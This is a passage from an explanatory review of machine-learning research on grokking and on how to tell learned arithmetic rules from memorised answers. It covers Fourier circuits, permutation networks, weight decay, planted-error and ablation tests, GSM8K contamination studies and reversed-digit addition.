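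In follow-up experiments, the pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113 and in about 80% of runs with different random starts. Nguyen's evidence is a little weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of patterns in the weights and neurons, with no ablations to show that the network depends on them. Still, it shows that researchers can miss a simple algorithm if they describe a network's inputs in the wrong terms.

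### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

Researchers disagree about what a network computes when it learns the table for permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Permutations form a group, as do the numbers under modular addition, but the order of the two inputs matters for permutations, so a single set of angles can't represent the whole table.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the Fourier algorithm is one case of a method that works for every finite group. Each element of a group can be represented by a matrix, a square array of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation, with rows (cos wa, −sin wa) and (sin wa, cos wa), and multiplying the rotations for a and b gives the identities that Nanda and colleagues found.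 To score a candidate answer c, the network would multiply this product by the matrix for the inverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. For modular addition, the sum is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one hidden layer. In their main network for permutations, they found traces of two sets of matrices. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other assigns +1 to permutations produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to those produced by an odd number. Scores calculated from these two sets accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the other 15% left the loss unchanged.

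Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the simple case of +1 and −1. They argue that its neurons track where individual objects end up.

Suppose one permutation (rearrangement) of five objects follows another. Object 1 ends up in place 5 if the first permutation moves it to some place and the second moves the contents of that place to place 5. A neuron can detect this by using a different number for each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first permutation contributes the number for the place where it puts object 1. The second contributes the number, with its sign reversed, for the place whose contents it moves to place 5. The two contributions add to zero exactly when the places match. Together, tests for all 25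 combinations of object and final place are enough to identify the resulting permutation. The permutations that put a given object in a given place form a set called a coset, and other neurons used other kinds of cosets.

To test this account, Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%, while reversing both left it intact, as expected if the two have to cancel. The neurons normally set negative totals to zero, which hides some of the mismatches. In a more telling test, the researchers used the absolute value instead, so that every mismatch would produce a signal. The loss dropped from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ without any retraining, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

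Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons together produce the right answer. In every network Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons fitted both descriptions, and their own explanation combines the two. The most common 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space just as the permutations rearrange the five objects. A neuron that responds to where one of these vectors goes therefore shows traces of both matrices and cosets.

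Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test for explanations. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The team turned the coset explanation and their own into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran these on 100 networks. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. When the researchers looked inside that half, they found that many of the networks differed from the explanation.

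A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in translating it into a proof. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that the coset explanation cannot describe, the results went in the same direction, so those alterations support the explanation less than they first appeared to. Researchers still lack a full explanation for about half of these networks, even though they can check every possible input and know the mathematics of the task completely.

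### The same algorithm inside larger tasks

The Fourier algorithm also appears in networks that have to do more than add. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", with addition modulo 59. The network has to find the value of b before it can add. The researchers withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1+3 was missing from training, so was c+3 with c=1. The network answered these withheld questions with 99.4% accuracy.

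The network used the same part of its second layer for addition whether a question gave the numbers directly or through letters. The signal entering the last MLP was nearly identical in both cases, and the neurons there followed the waves that the Fourier algorithm predicts. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this part and ran it on all pairs of numbers, it was 99.94% accurate. This is modest evidence that a network can reuse an operation it has learned, but the reuse was not spontaneous, since training included questions with letters throughout. The network could answer questions with two letters only when these were at least about a fifth as common as questions with none.

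The algorithm doesn't depend on written symbols either. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an image. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received two pictures and had to generate the letter for their sum modulo 23. It trained on 90% of the pairs. Whenever the researchers held out a pair, they also held out its reverse, so the model could not get the answer from a training pair with the same letters swapped.

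With one fixed picture for each number, the model showed grokking and relied mainly on the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its attention layer contained sines and cosines of the separate numbers, and the next layer contained their products, with the signs and pairings the addition identities require. Kim and colleagues then trained a model on 256 different pictures of each letter. This model did the arithmetic early in denoising and refined the letter's appearance later. If the researchers gave it a noisy picture of a wrong answer at an early stage, it could still replace the letter with the right one. Past a certain point, it only cleaned up the wrong letter.

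## Why does training end in a rule instead of a list of memorised answers?

A rule and a stored list of answers fit the training pairs equally well, yet many of the networks described so far learned the rule.

One difference is that a list of answers takes less storage than a rule for a handful of pairs, but more for thousands. Picking one answer out of 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so a list of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, and a list of the 30% used for training takes about 26,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts such a table with the rule, a single operation shared by every pair. With five frequencies, the Fourier algorithm still needs a stored sine and cosine for each input number at each frequency, or 1,130 values. But that total is the same whether the network trains on 1,000 pairs or 12,000, while every extra pair makes the list longer.

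This count doesn't explain the outcome of training by itself, because the networks have room for the whole list. Something in training must favour the rule, which takes less room.

### Why a list needs larger weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay makes training end in a rule instead of a list of memorised answers. Training continues to change a network after it gets every training answer right. If the right answer scores 10 points more than each of the other 112, the loss is about 0.005. Doubling all the scores increases the lead to 20 and cuts the loss to about 0.0000002, so training keeps pushing the scores up, usually by enlarging the weights. Weight decay pulls the weights back down. Together, these pressures favour the mechanism that gets the largest lead from the smallest weights, a property the researchers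 call efficiency. They measure the size of the weights by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

A memorising mechanism has to change for almost every new training pair, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. A rule already gives the right answer for the new pair, so its weights need not grow. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier algorithm. The more pairs the memorising networks had to store, the larger the weight norm they needed to reach a given score. The norm the Fourier networks needed did not depend on the number of pairs.

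The list and the rule should therefore be equally efficient at some critical data size, and a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the training set shrinks below that size. The researchers trained networks on the whole addition table until they reached 100% accuracy, then continued training on only part of it. Below a threshold, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. They had predicted that the threshold wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because the strength doesn't change which solution is more efficient, and the threshold was the same for every strength they tried. These networks already had a rule that answered all their remaining training questions, yet further training replaced it with memorisation. This is good evidence that efficiency matters, at least when weight decay is present.

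When the training set is near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the rule and memorised answers. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six finished with intermediate accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at intermediate levels for millions of passes through the data before fully generalising.

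Efficiency explains the delay only if the network also learns the rule more slowly than the list. In a simple simulation, the delay disappeared when the researchers made the rule and the list develop at the same speed. They don't explain why the rule develops more slowly in real networks.

### Networks that generalise without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole cause, because the network in Power and colleagues' division run generalised without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, has a similar effect.

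In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a small network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network showed grokking while its weight norm increased, so grokking does not always require the weights to shrink.

Their explanation concerns the network's features, the internal quantities from which it calculates its scores. These start out random. A network can sometimes fit its training data with such small changes to its weights that the features hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. Its output is then close to

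f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where x is the question, w₀ the starting weights and w the current ones. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) shows how each weight affects the output at the start, and it stays fixed, so the network only finds new ways to combine its random features. That can be enough for the training questions but doesn't generalise on a task like modular addition. In later, "rich" training, the features themselves change to suit the task.

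Kumar and colleagues controlled this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the answers, so training is lazier and the delay is longer. A small α forces the features to change early. In the transformer design that Nanda and colleagues studied, setting α to 0.15 removed the delay with the same data and task. Large starting weights also make training lazier, which may be why earlier researchers linked the delay to weight size.

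However, the features start improving before the jump. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the final layer of several networks separately from the earlier layers. The earlier layers improved gradually from the start, while the final layer adapted faster and fitted the training questions. Test accuracy therefore jumps even though the features improve slowly, as Nanda and colleagues had found for the Fourier algorithm.

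Many networks still fail to generalise without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these failures to rounding errors. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the right answer's contribution to that total is scaled to 1, an answer 17 points behind contributes e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small to 1 gives exactly 1. Once every wrong answer is far enough behind, the computer calculates a loss of zero, and training on that question no longer raises the right answer's score.

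Networks trained without weight decay on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 reached this point before they made any progress on held-out questions. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. With this change, the networks generalised without weight decay, while their weight norms rose substantially.

The same researchers attribute the delay to the way the weights grow. After a network fits its training data, the updates mostly enlarge the existing weights in proportion. In a simple network with L layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every score by cᴸ, which reduces the loss but leaves every answer the same. When the researchers removed this part of each update, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorisation. The delay also disappeared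 when they represented each number by 14 random bits instead of giving it its own input. This makes the pairs harder to memorise, and accuracy on training and held-out questions rose together.

On this view, weight decay helps because it counteracts the useless growth. Kumar and colleagues could train their network without it because their loss, squared error, penalises scores for overshooting their targets. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise under those conditions. Their experiments explain why learning stalls, but not why the remaining updates should lead to a rule.

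### Why the rule consists of waves

One possible reason is that training tends to increase the margin, which is the smallest lead, across all the questions, that the right answer's score has over the best wrong answer's. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in networks whose scores scale with their weights in this way, training beyond 100% accuracy increases the margin relative to the weight norm. This happens even without weight decay, unless rounding errors stop it. A large margin for a given norm is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

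Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that for one kind of network, the largest possible margin on modular addition requires Fourier features. The network has a single hidden layer. Each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the total, and multiplies the result by a further weight for each candidate answer c. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, every maximum-margin solution consists of neurons with the weights

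- u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + θ₁)
- v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ₂)
- w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ₃), with θ₁ + θ₂ = θ₃.

The size λ, the frequency k and the shifts θ can differ from neuron to neuron. Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the term 2u(a)v(b), a product of cosines like those in the addition formulas. Some solutions that don't use single frequencies also get every answer right, but their margins are smaller.

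In the researchers' experiments, networks of this kind approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron used a single frequency. In a more conventional network trained with an ordinary weight penalty, one frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the strength of a neuron's input weights.

The theorem leaves some things unexplained. It assumes the network trains on the complete table, so there are no held-out questions to generalise to. It also measures weight size in an unusual way and requires every frequency to appear, all 56 for p = 113, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five. And it describes the best solution without showing that training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) partly fills this last gap for a similar network, whose training passes through a series of plateaus, each corresponding to a new Fourier feature. The theorem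 is still the most precise explanation available for why unrelated networks arrive at trigonometry.

### How well researchers can predict the delay

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) divides training into a fast phase, in which the network fits its data, and a slow phase, in which it drifts towards smaller weights that fit the data equally well. If the delay is the time this shrinking takes, a formula should predict it. With learning rate η (the size of each update) and weight decay λ, plain gradient descent multiplies the weights by about 1 − ηλ at each step once the loss is low. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, derive from this

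delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its data, and V* is its value when held-out accuracy rises. The factor κ corrects for AdamW, the usual training method in these experiments. They measured it at about 0.24 for one-layer transformers, so the weights shrink about four times more slowly than under plain gradient descent. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, halving V takes about 1,400 steps.

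The researchers set κ and V* from one training configuration and then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The delay varies by about 20% between runs that differ only in their random starts, so the formula could hardly be more accurate. But it requires the weight norm at memorisation, so it can't predict the delay before training starts.

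They also intervened just after memorisation, either freezing the weight norm or switching off weight decay. None of these six networks generalised, while all three left alone did. In a second paper, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm at various levels throughout training. The networks generalised at every level close to the usual one, but the time needed rose exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. The frozen networks in the first paper might therefore have generalised eventually. The researchers don't claim that the norm matters everywhere. Its influence weakens, for instance, in networks with layers that rescale their internal signals.

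Some runs are much less predictable. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained the same two-layer network five times on 20% of the table modulo 97, changing only the random start. Four runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth hadn't generalised after 400,000. Too little or too much weight decay prevented grokking.

Larger tables shorten the delay, as larger training shares do. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the average delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127. It fell partly because memorisation took longer, as we would expect from the counting argument, since the number of answers to store grows with p².

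In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) removed the delay by giving a network part of the solution. They mainly studied the table for rearrangements of five objects, using 40% of its entries for training. They used the table's symmetries to calculate in advance which patterns the network's stored lists for the 120 rearrangements should follow. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the sine and cosine of a frequency. When they restricted the lists to these patterns and changed nothing else, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. The restricted networks generalised even without weight decay.

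Giving networks a partial head start shortened the delay by a predictable amount. A curve fitted only to those networks predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, within 1.4% of the real figure. The prediction was that accurate only for the median, since individual runs took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the delay is the time a network takes to find the right features. Shrinking weights may drive that search in ordinary training. Truong and colleagues found that Fourier features strengthen in modular addition while the weight norm falls, but they didn't alter the features to test the connection.

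### What happens to the stored answers

Memorisation loses influence during grokking. In the ordinary runs that Jeong and colleagues tracked, the memorised part of the network's scores shrank as the part that follows the rule took over. Nanda and colleagues had seen a similar clean-up in modular addition. These results might suggest that one section of the network stores answers and another takes over with the rule.

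In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) tested a version of this idea in which the MLPs memorise and attention later generalises. To measure how much each component helped, Yang took 12 two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 47 and replaced the outputs of different components with their averages, in every combination. When the networks had only memorised the training answers, attention already contributed more to those answers than the MLPs did, the opposite of what the idea predicts. When the networks generalised, the token lists, attention and MLPs each became more useful for held-out questions, by 0.85 to 1.01 bits per question.

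The main change was in how the existing components represented numbers. After the jump, removing the main frequencies from the first attention layer did 2.8 bits more damage per held-out question than before, and 1.1 bits more per training question. The networks had come to use the waves even for questions whose answers they had memorised earlier. Yang concludes that grokking recodes a circuit already spread across the network, though the MLPs may still hold some memorised answers.

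## How can a learned rule be told apart from memorised answers?

A network can learn a rule and also memorise some answers, so researchers use several tests that rule out different explanations for its accuracy.

### Questions kept out of training

The most common test holds back a random share of the questions. A list of training answers doesn't contain the answers to these, so a network that fills in the missing 70% of an addition table must have learned more than the list, though perhaps not much more. When Power and colleagues split the addition table at random, 3 + 5 could land in the training set and 5 + 3 among the held-out questions. A network that memorised half of the table and ignored the order of the two numbers would get about half of the held-out sums right without adding anything. This could explain a middling score, but not a perfect one. Kim and colleagues prevented this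 by always holding out a pair together with its reverse.

Random held-out questions contain the same numbers as the training questions. Excluding every question with a particular number, digit or range from training is a harder test, but it is not very informative when each number is an arbitrary token, because even a network that added all the other numbers perfectly would fail on the missing one. The test becomes informative when the questions write numbers in digits, as in ordinary addition, because a missing number then consists of symbols that also occur in other numbers.

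Passing such a test is good evidence that a network has learned a method that extends beyond its training data. A failure is harder to interpret, because a network may have a sound method for six-digit numbers but no trained weights for a seventh digit. The drop from 76% to 50% that Saxton and colleagues measured on larger and longer problems could be due to this kind of limit or to the lack of any sound method.

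### Wrong answers planted in the training data

No rule for addition will produce a wrong answer that researchers inserted at random. If a network gives that answer, it has stored it.

Power and colleagues planted up to 3,000 errors by giving some training equations the answers to others. Every network learned the wrong answers along with the correct ones, reaching 100% accuracy on its training answers, and the errors hardly changed how long that took. Up to 1,000 errors, in a table of at least 9,000 entries, had little effect on held-out accuracy, but many errors did stop the networks from generalising when the training set was a small share of the table.

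Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, went further and replaced the answers to 35% of the training questions with random ones. Their main network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, so about 1,650 of its 4,700 training answers were random. Without weight decay, it still reached nearly 100% on both the training answers and the held-out questions. The network had therefore memorised over a thousand wrong answers without showing a gap between the two scores, which is the usual sign of memorisation.

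With strong weight decay, the network ended up answering 100% of held-out questions correctly but matched only about 65% of its training answers, because it now gave the true sums for the questions with planted errors. It had first fitted the errors and then dropped them. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, since Power and colleagues reported only that each network reached 100% at some point.

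Planted errors can't show how a network answers the training questions that have correct answers, because memorised answers and a learned rule's answers would be the same for those questions. Planting errors also changes the training data, so the network being tested differs slightly from the one researchers wanted to study.

### Removing the suspected mechanism

If researchers know what a rule looks like inside a network, they can remove it and see which answers disappear. In networks that add with Fourier features, the weights of the useful neurons follow waves. Doshi and colleagues therefore scored every neuron by how close its weights came to a single wave. If the waves in a neuron's weights have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the score is

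(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …) / (s₁² + s₂² + …)².

The score is 1 for a single frequency, 1/2 for two equally strong frequencies, and close to zero for an even spread over all frequencies. The neurons of the network that had learned both the rule and the errors fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network reproduced fewer of the planted errors, while held-out accuracy stayed high. When they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, held-out accuracy fell, but the network kept giving the planted errors. Accuracy on the correct training answers also fell, which the planted errors alone could not have shown. The network apparently relied on the rule for these answers and had stored mainly the exceptions.

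This is the strongest test because it changes the proposed cause and checks the effect. It is also the hardest to apply because it requires a fairly exact idea of the mechanism. Researchers have such an idea for modular addition, but they still can't fully explain about half of the permutation networks that Wu and colleagues examined.

### Greatest common divisors: a partial rule with high accuracy

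A network's mistakes can also show what it learned, without anyone examining its internal workings. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers from scratch to find the largest whole number that divides two others. The numbers went up to a million, which allows a trillion pairs, so hardly any test pair had appeared in training. Charton wrote the numbers in different bases and measured both the model's accuracy on random pairs and how many of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 it could get right.

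| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors up to 100 that the model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |
| 997 | 61.3% | 1 |

The first measure overstates what a model has learned, because most random pairs of numbers have a small greatest common divisor. The chance that it equals k is 6/(π²k²), or 61% for k = 1. The model for base 997 scored 61% by answering 1 every time.

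The base-2 model learned to count the zeros at the end of each number. A binary number is divisible by 2 if it ends in one zero, by 4 if it ends in two, and so on. In binary, 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100. The smaller count of final zeros is two, so the model answers 2² = 4, which is the correct greatest common divisor. For 7 and 14, which are 111 and 1110, the smaller count is zero, so it answers 2⁰ = 1, although the right answer is 7.

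In base 10, the model got the greatest common divisor of two numbers right exactly when that divisor was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 multiplied by 1, 5 or 25. For any other pair, it gave the largest such product that divides both numbers, such as 5 instead of 15 for 30 and 45. These rules predicted almost all of the model's answers, right and wrong.

The model had therefore learned a correct test of divisibility that works only for divisors related to the base. This is a heuristic, not memorised pairs or a general method for finding greatest common divisors, but the model would still have scored 85% on a random held-out test.

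In base 1000, one model seemed to stop improving for 100 rounds of 300,000 examples each. Then, within about five rounds, it learned to recognise the divisor 3, which has no simple connection to the base. What the models learned also depended on the mix of examples. When Charton made small numbers much more common in training, the base-10 model went from 13 correct divisors to 48. The best model, trained with more small numbers and more large divisors, reached 91.

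### The Collatz sequence: a good deal learned with low accuracy

Accuracy can also understate what a model has learned. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number by (3n + 1)/2. Their models received an odd number and had to give a later term directly. Calculating that term takes two loops, one that applies the odd rule until the result is even and another that halves the result until it is odd again. The lengths of both loops depend on the starting number.

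The researchers trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in the best bases (16, 24 and 32), 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Yet all the models learned the same kinds of numbers in the same order. Numbers of the same kind share a binary ending, which determines the lengths of both loops. Within a kind, a model was right either almost always or almost never.

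The base-11 model had learned only numbers ending in 001 or 1011. The table shows its pattern on small numbers.

| Start | In binary | Calculation | Right answer | Answer by the base-11 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1001 | 9 → 14 → 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 1011 | 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 13 | 1101 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 | 5 | 10 |

For 13, the model does the arithmetic correctly but halves once instead of twice. It makes this kind of mistake on another 37% of the test questions, so about three quarters of its answers are either right or wrong by an exact power of two. The base-31 model for common divisors scored higher, at 61%, but it had learned less mathematics and could do little more than answer 1.

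Charton and Narayanan conclude that the models learn deep mathematical properties of the problem and have most trouble with the lengths of the loops. The evidence for this is good, but even the best models hadn't learned a loop of unlimited length. The base-24 model was never right when the first loop had 11 or more steps. Only about one odd number in a thousand needs that many, so the failure barely affects accuracy on a random test.

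### Common numbers and rare ones

These tests require control over the training data. Outside researchers usually don't even know what a large language model was trained on, so they can't be sure that any published question is new to it.

GPT-J, a model with six billion weights whose training text is public, was an early exception. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in that text and compared the counts with the model's accuracy. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right. Accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the rarest tenth. Even between 23 and 24, accuracy differed by more than 20 points. On addition, where the model scored 88%, the gap between the most common and rarest tenths was 17 points.

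A model with a general method of multiplication should not do so much worse on 23. Still, higher accuracy on frequent numbers is weak evidence of memorised answers, because many common numbers, such as 10 and 50, are also easy to multiply by. A network can also need frequent examples to learn a rule, as Charton's experiments with small numbers show. The model tested was bad at multiplication, and its results provide little evidence about current models.

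### New and altered school problems

A more direct approach is to write new questions. GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, has been online long enough to end up in many models' training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from language models and kept them private. To check that the new problems were no harder, they gave both sets to people with a 15-minute limit. On average, people solved 4.1 problems from the old set and 4.4 from the new one.

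Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on the old ones, and some families, Phi and Mistral among others, showed a drop at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Memorisation did not rule out skill, since Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

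In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

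| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The irrelevant clauses exposed a weakness, but 185 isn't a memorised answer. It looks more like the result of a heuristic that applies an operation to every number in a problem.

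The evidence from new names and numbers is much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, so some models may simply have made more arithmetic errors. When they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they reported would not be significant under a test that other researchers prefer. With only 100 original problems, however, a real drop of a few points would be hard to detect, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the other models were unaffected.

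In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), every recent model tested on the altered problems scored lower on them than on the originals. The models in *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) also did notably worse on average when changes to GSM8K problems could include an added sentence that alters the calculation. Such a change may make a problem harder as well as unfamiliar, so the lower scores can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

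*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two weaker models on variations of the same 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with rewording, spelling errors and changes of format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context. But these tests kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still pass. Problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out that there is no answer, were more revealing. All four models did badly on these and tended to calculate a number anyway. They evidently had a procedure and not just a list of answers, but they often failed to check whether it applied.

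### Measuring memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, try to measure memorisation itself. Their starting point is that a correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" doesn't prove that a model stored it, because a model that can calculate would give the same 31 digits. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the subject. The memorised part of an answer is roughly

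log₂(probability under the model / probability under the reference),

counted as zero if the model does no better than the reference. If the reference can work out the answer, the memorised part is close to zero. A random answer modulo 97 is different. Even a perfect reference gives it a probability of only 1/97, so a model that is certain of it has memorised log₂ 97, or 6.6 bits. On real text, the result depends on the choice of reference, for which the researchers used larger models or models trained on more data.

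Training transformers on random sequences shows how much they can memorise, because random sequences contain no rule to learn. In one such experiment, the stored information grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure isn't universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight from a similar experiment with random answers and a different set of transformers.

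By either figure, the networks of Power and colleagues could store at least 300,000 bits, about ten times what the answers to half of the table modulo 97 require. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text began to generalise when the data exceeded the models' capacity, perhaps because they then had to share information between examples. Power and colleagues' small networks generalised with capacity to spare, so a model doesn't have to run out of capacity before it can generalise.

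A large model can memorise only a tiny part of its training data, but it still has room for the benchmark questions that researchers use to test it. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights holds about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one recent model of that size did, it has about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. At ten bits per answer, all the answers in GSM8K would take up 85,000 bits, or 0.0003% of the model's capacity.

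## How much ordinary arithmetic can be learned from bare sums?

In the modular experiments, each number was one arbitrary token. Ordinary arithmetic uses numbers written in digits, so a model that reads one character at a time must also learn that the 8 in 128 counts units and the 1 counts hundreds, and that one column can carry into the next.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested whether a small model could learn addition from bare answers. They trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights from scratch on sums of two numbers up to 999. Its vocabulary was the ten digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and a line break. The training sets contained at most 10,000 of the million possible sums, so a model that only memorised them could answer no more than about 1% of all sums.

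A random draw of 10,000 examples would include about one sum of two single-digit numbers. The researchers included all 100 such sums, and made sums with zero, one, two and three carries equally common. This balancing improved accuracy in all cases.

### Answers written backwards

When the researchers wrote the sums normally, as in "128+367=495", accuracy levelled off at just over 85% with 10,000 examples. They then reversed only the digits of each answer, so the example became "128+367=594". In this format, the model went from being unable to add to being almost always right as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples.

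The likely reason is the carry. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so in the normal format it starts with the 4 of 495. To get that digit, it has to add the 1 and the 3 and account for any carry from the tens column. In 128 + 367 there is none, because 2 + 6 plus the carry from 8 + 7 is only 9. In 138 + 367, the same carry from the units brings the tens to 10, and the answer is 505. In 132 + 367, the units don't carry, and the answer is 499. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the last digits of the question. Lee and colleagues prove that a method that writes the first digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers.

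In the reversed format, the model starts with the 5, which depends only on the 8 and the 7. The next digit depends on the 2, the 6 and the carry. The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the model can work it out from the previous column, since 8 + 7 carries a one. It can find every later digit the same way, from the two digits being added in that column and the three digits in the previous one, counting the answer digit it has already written.

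The comparison slightly favours the reversed format, because only its examples had a dollar sign at each end. The researchers had seen both formats improve when they padded the numbers to a fixed length, and later found that a single marker had the same effect, but they left the normal sums unmarked as a baseline. Some of the shortfall in normal order may also have little to do with arithmetic, because a model trained only on normal sums did better when the prompt put another sum and its answer before the question, even if that answer was wrong.

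Models that learn to add don't necessarily learn the way children do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small transformers that did not master the digits in the order taught at school, from the units upwards. In the same paper, writing out intermediate steps made training much faster but did not make the models follow that order.

### Filling in a table with missing rows

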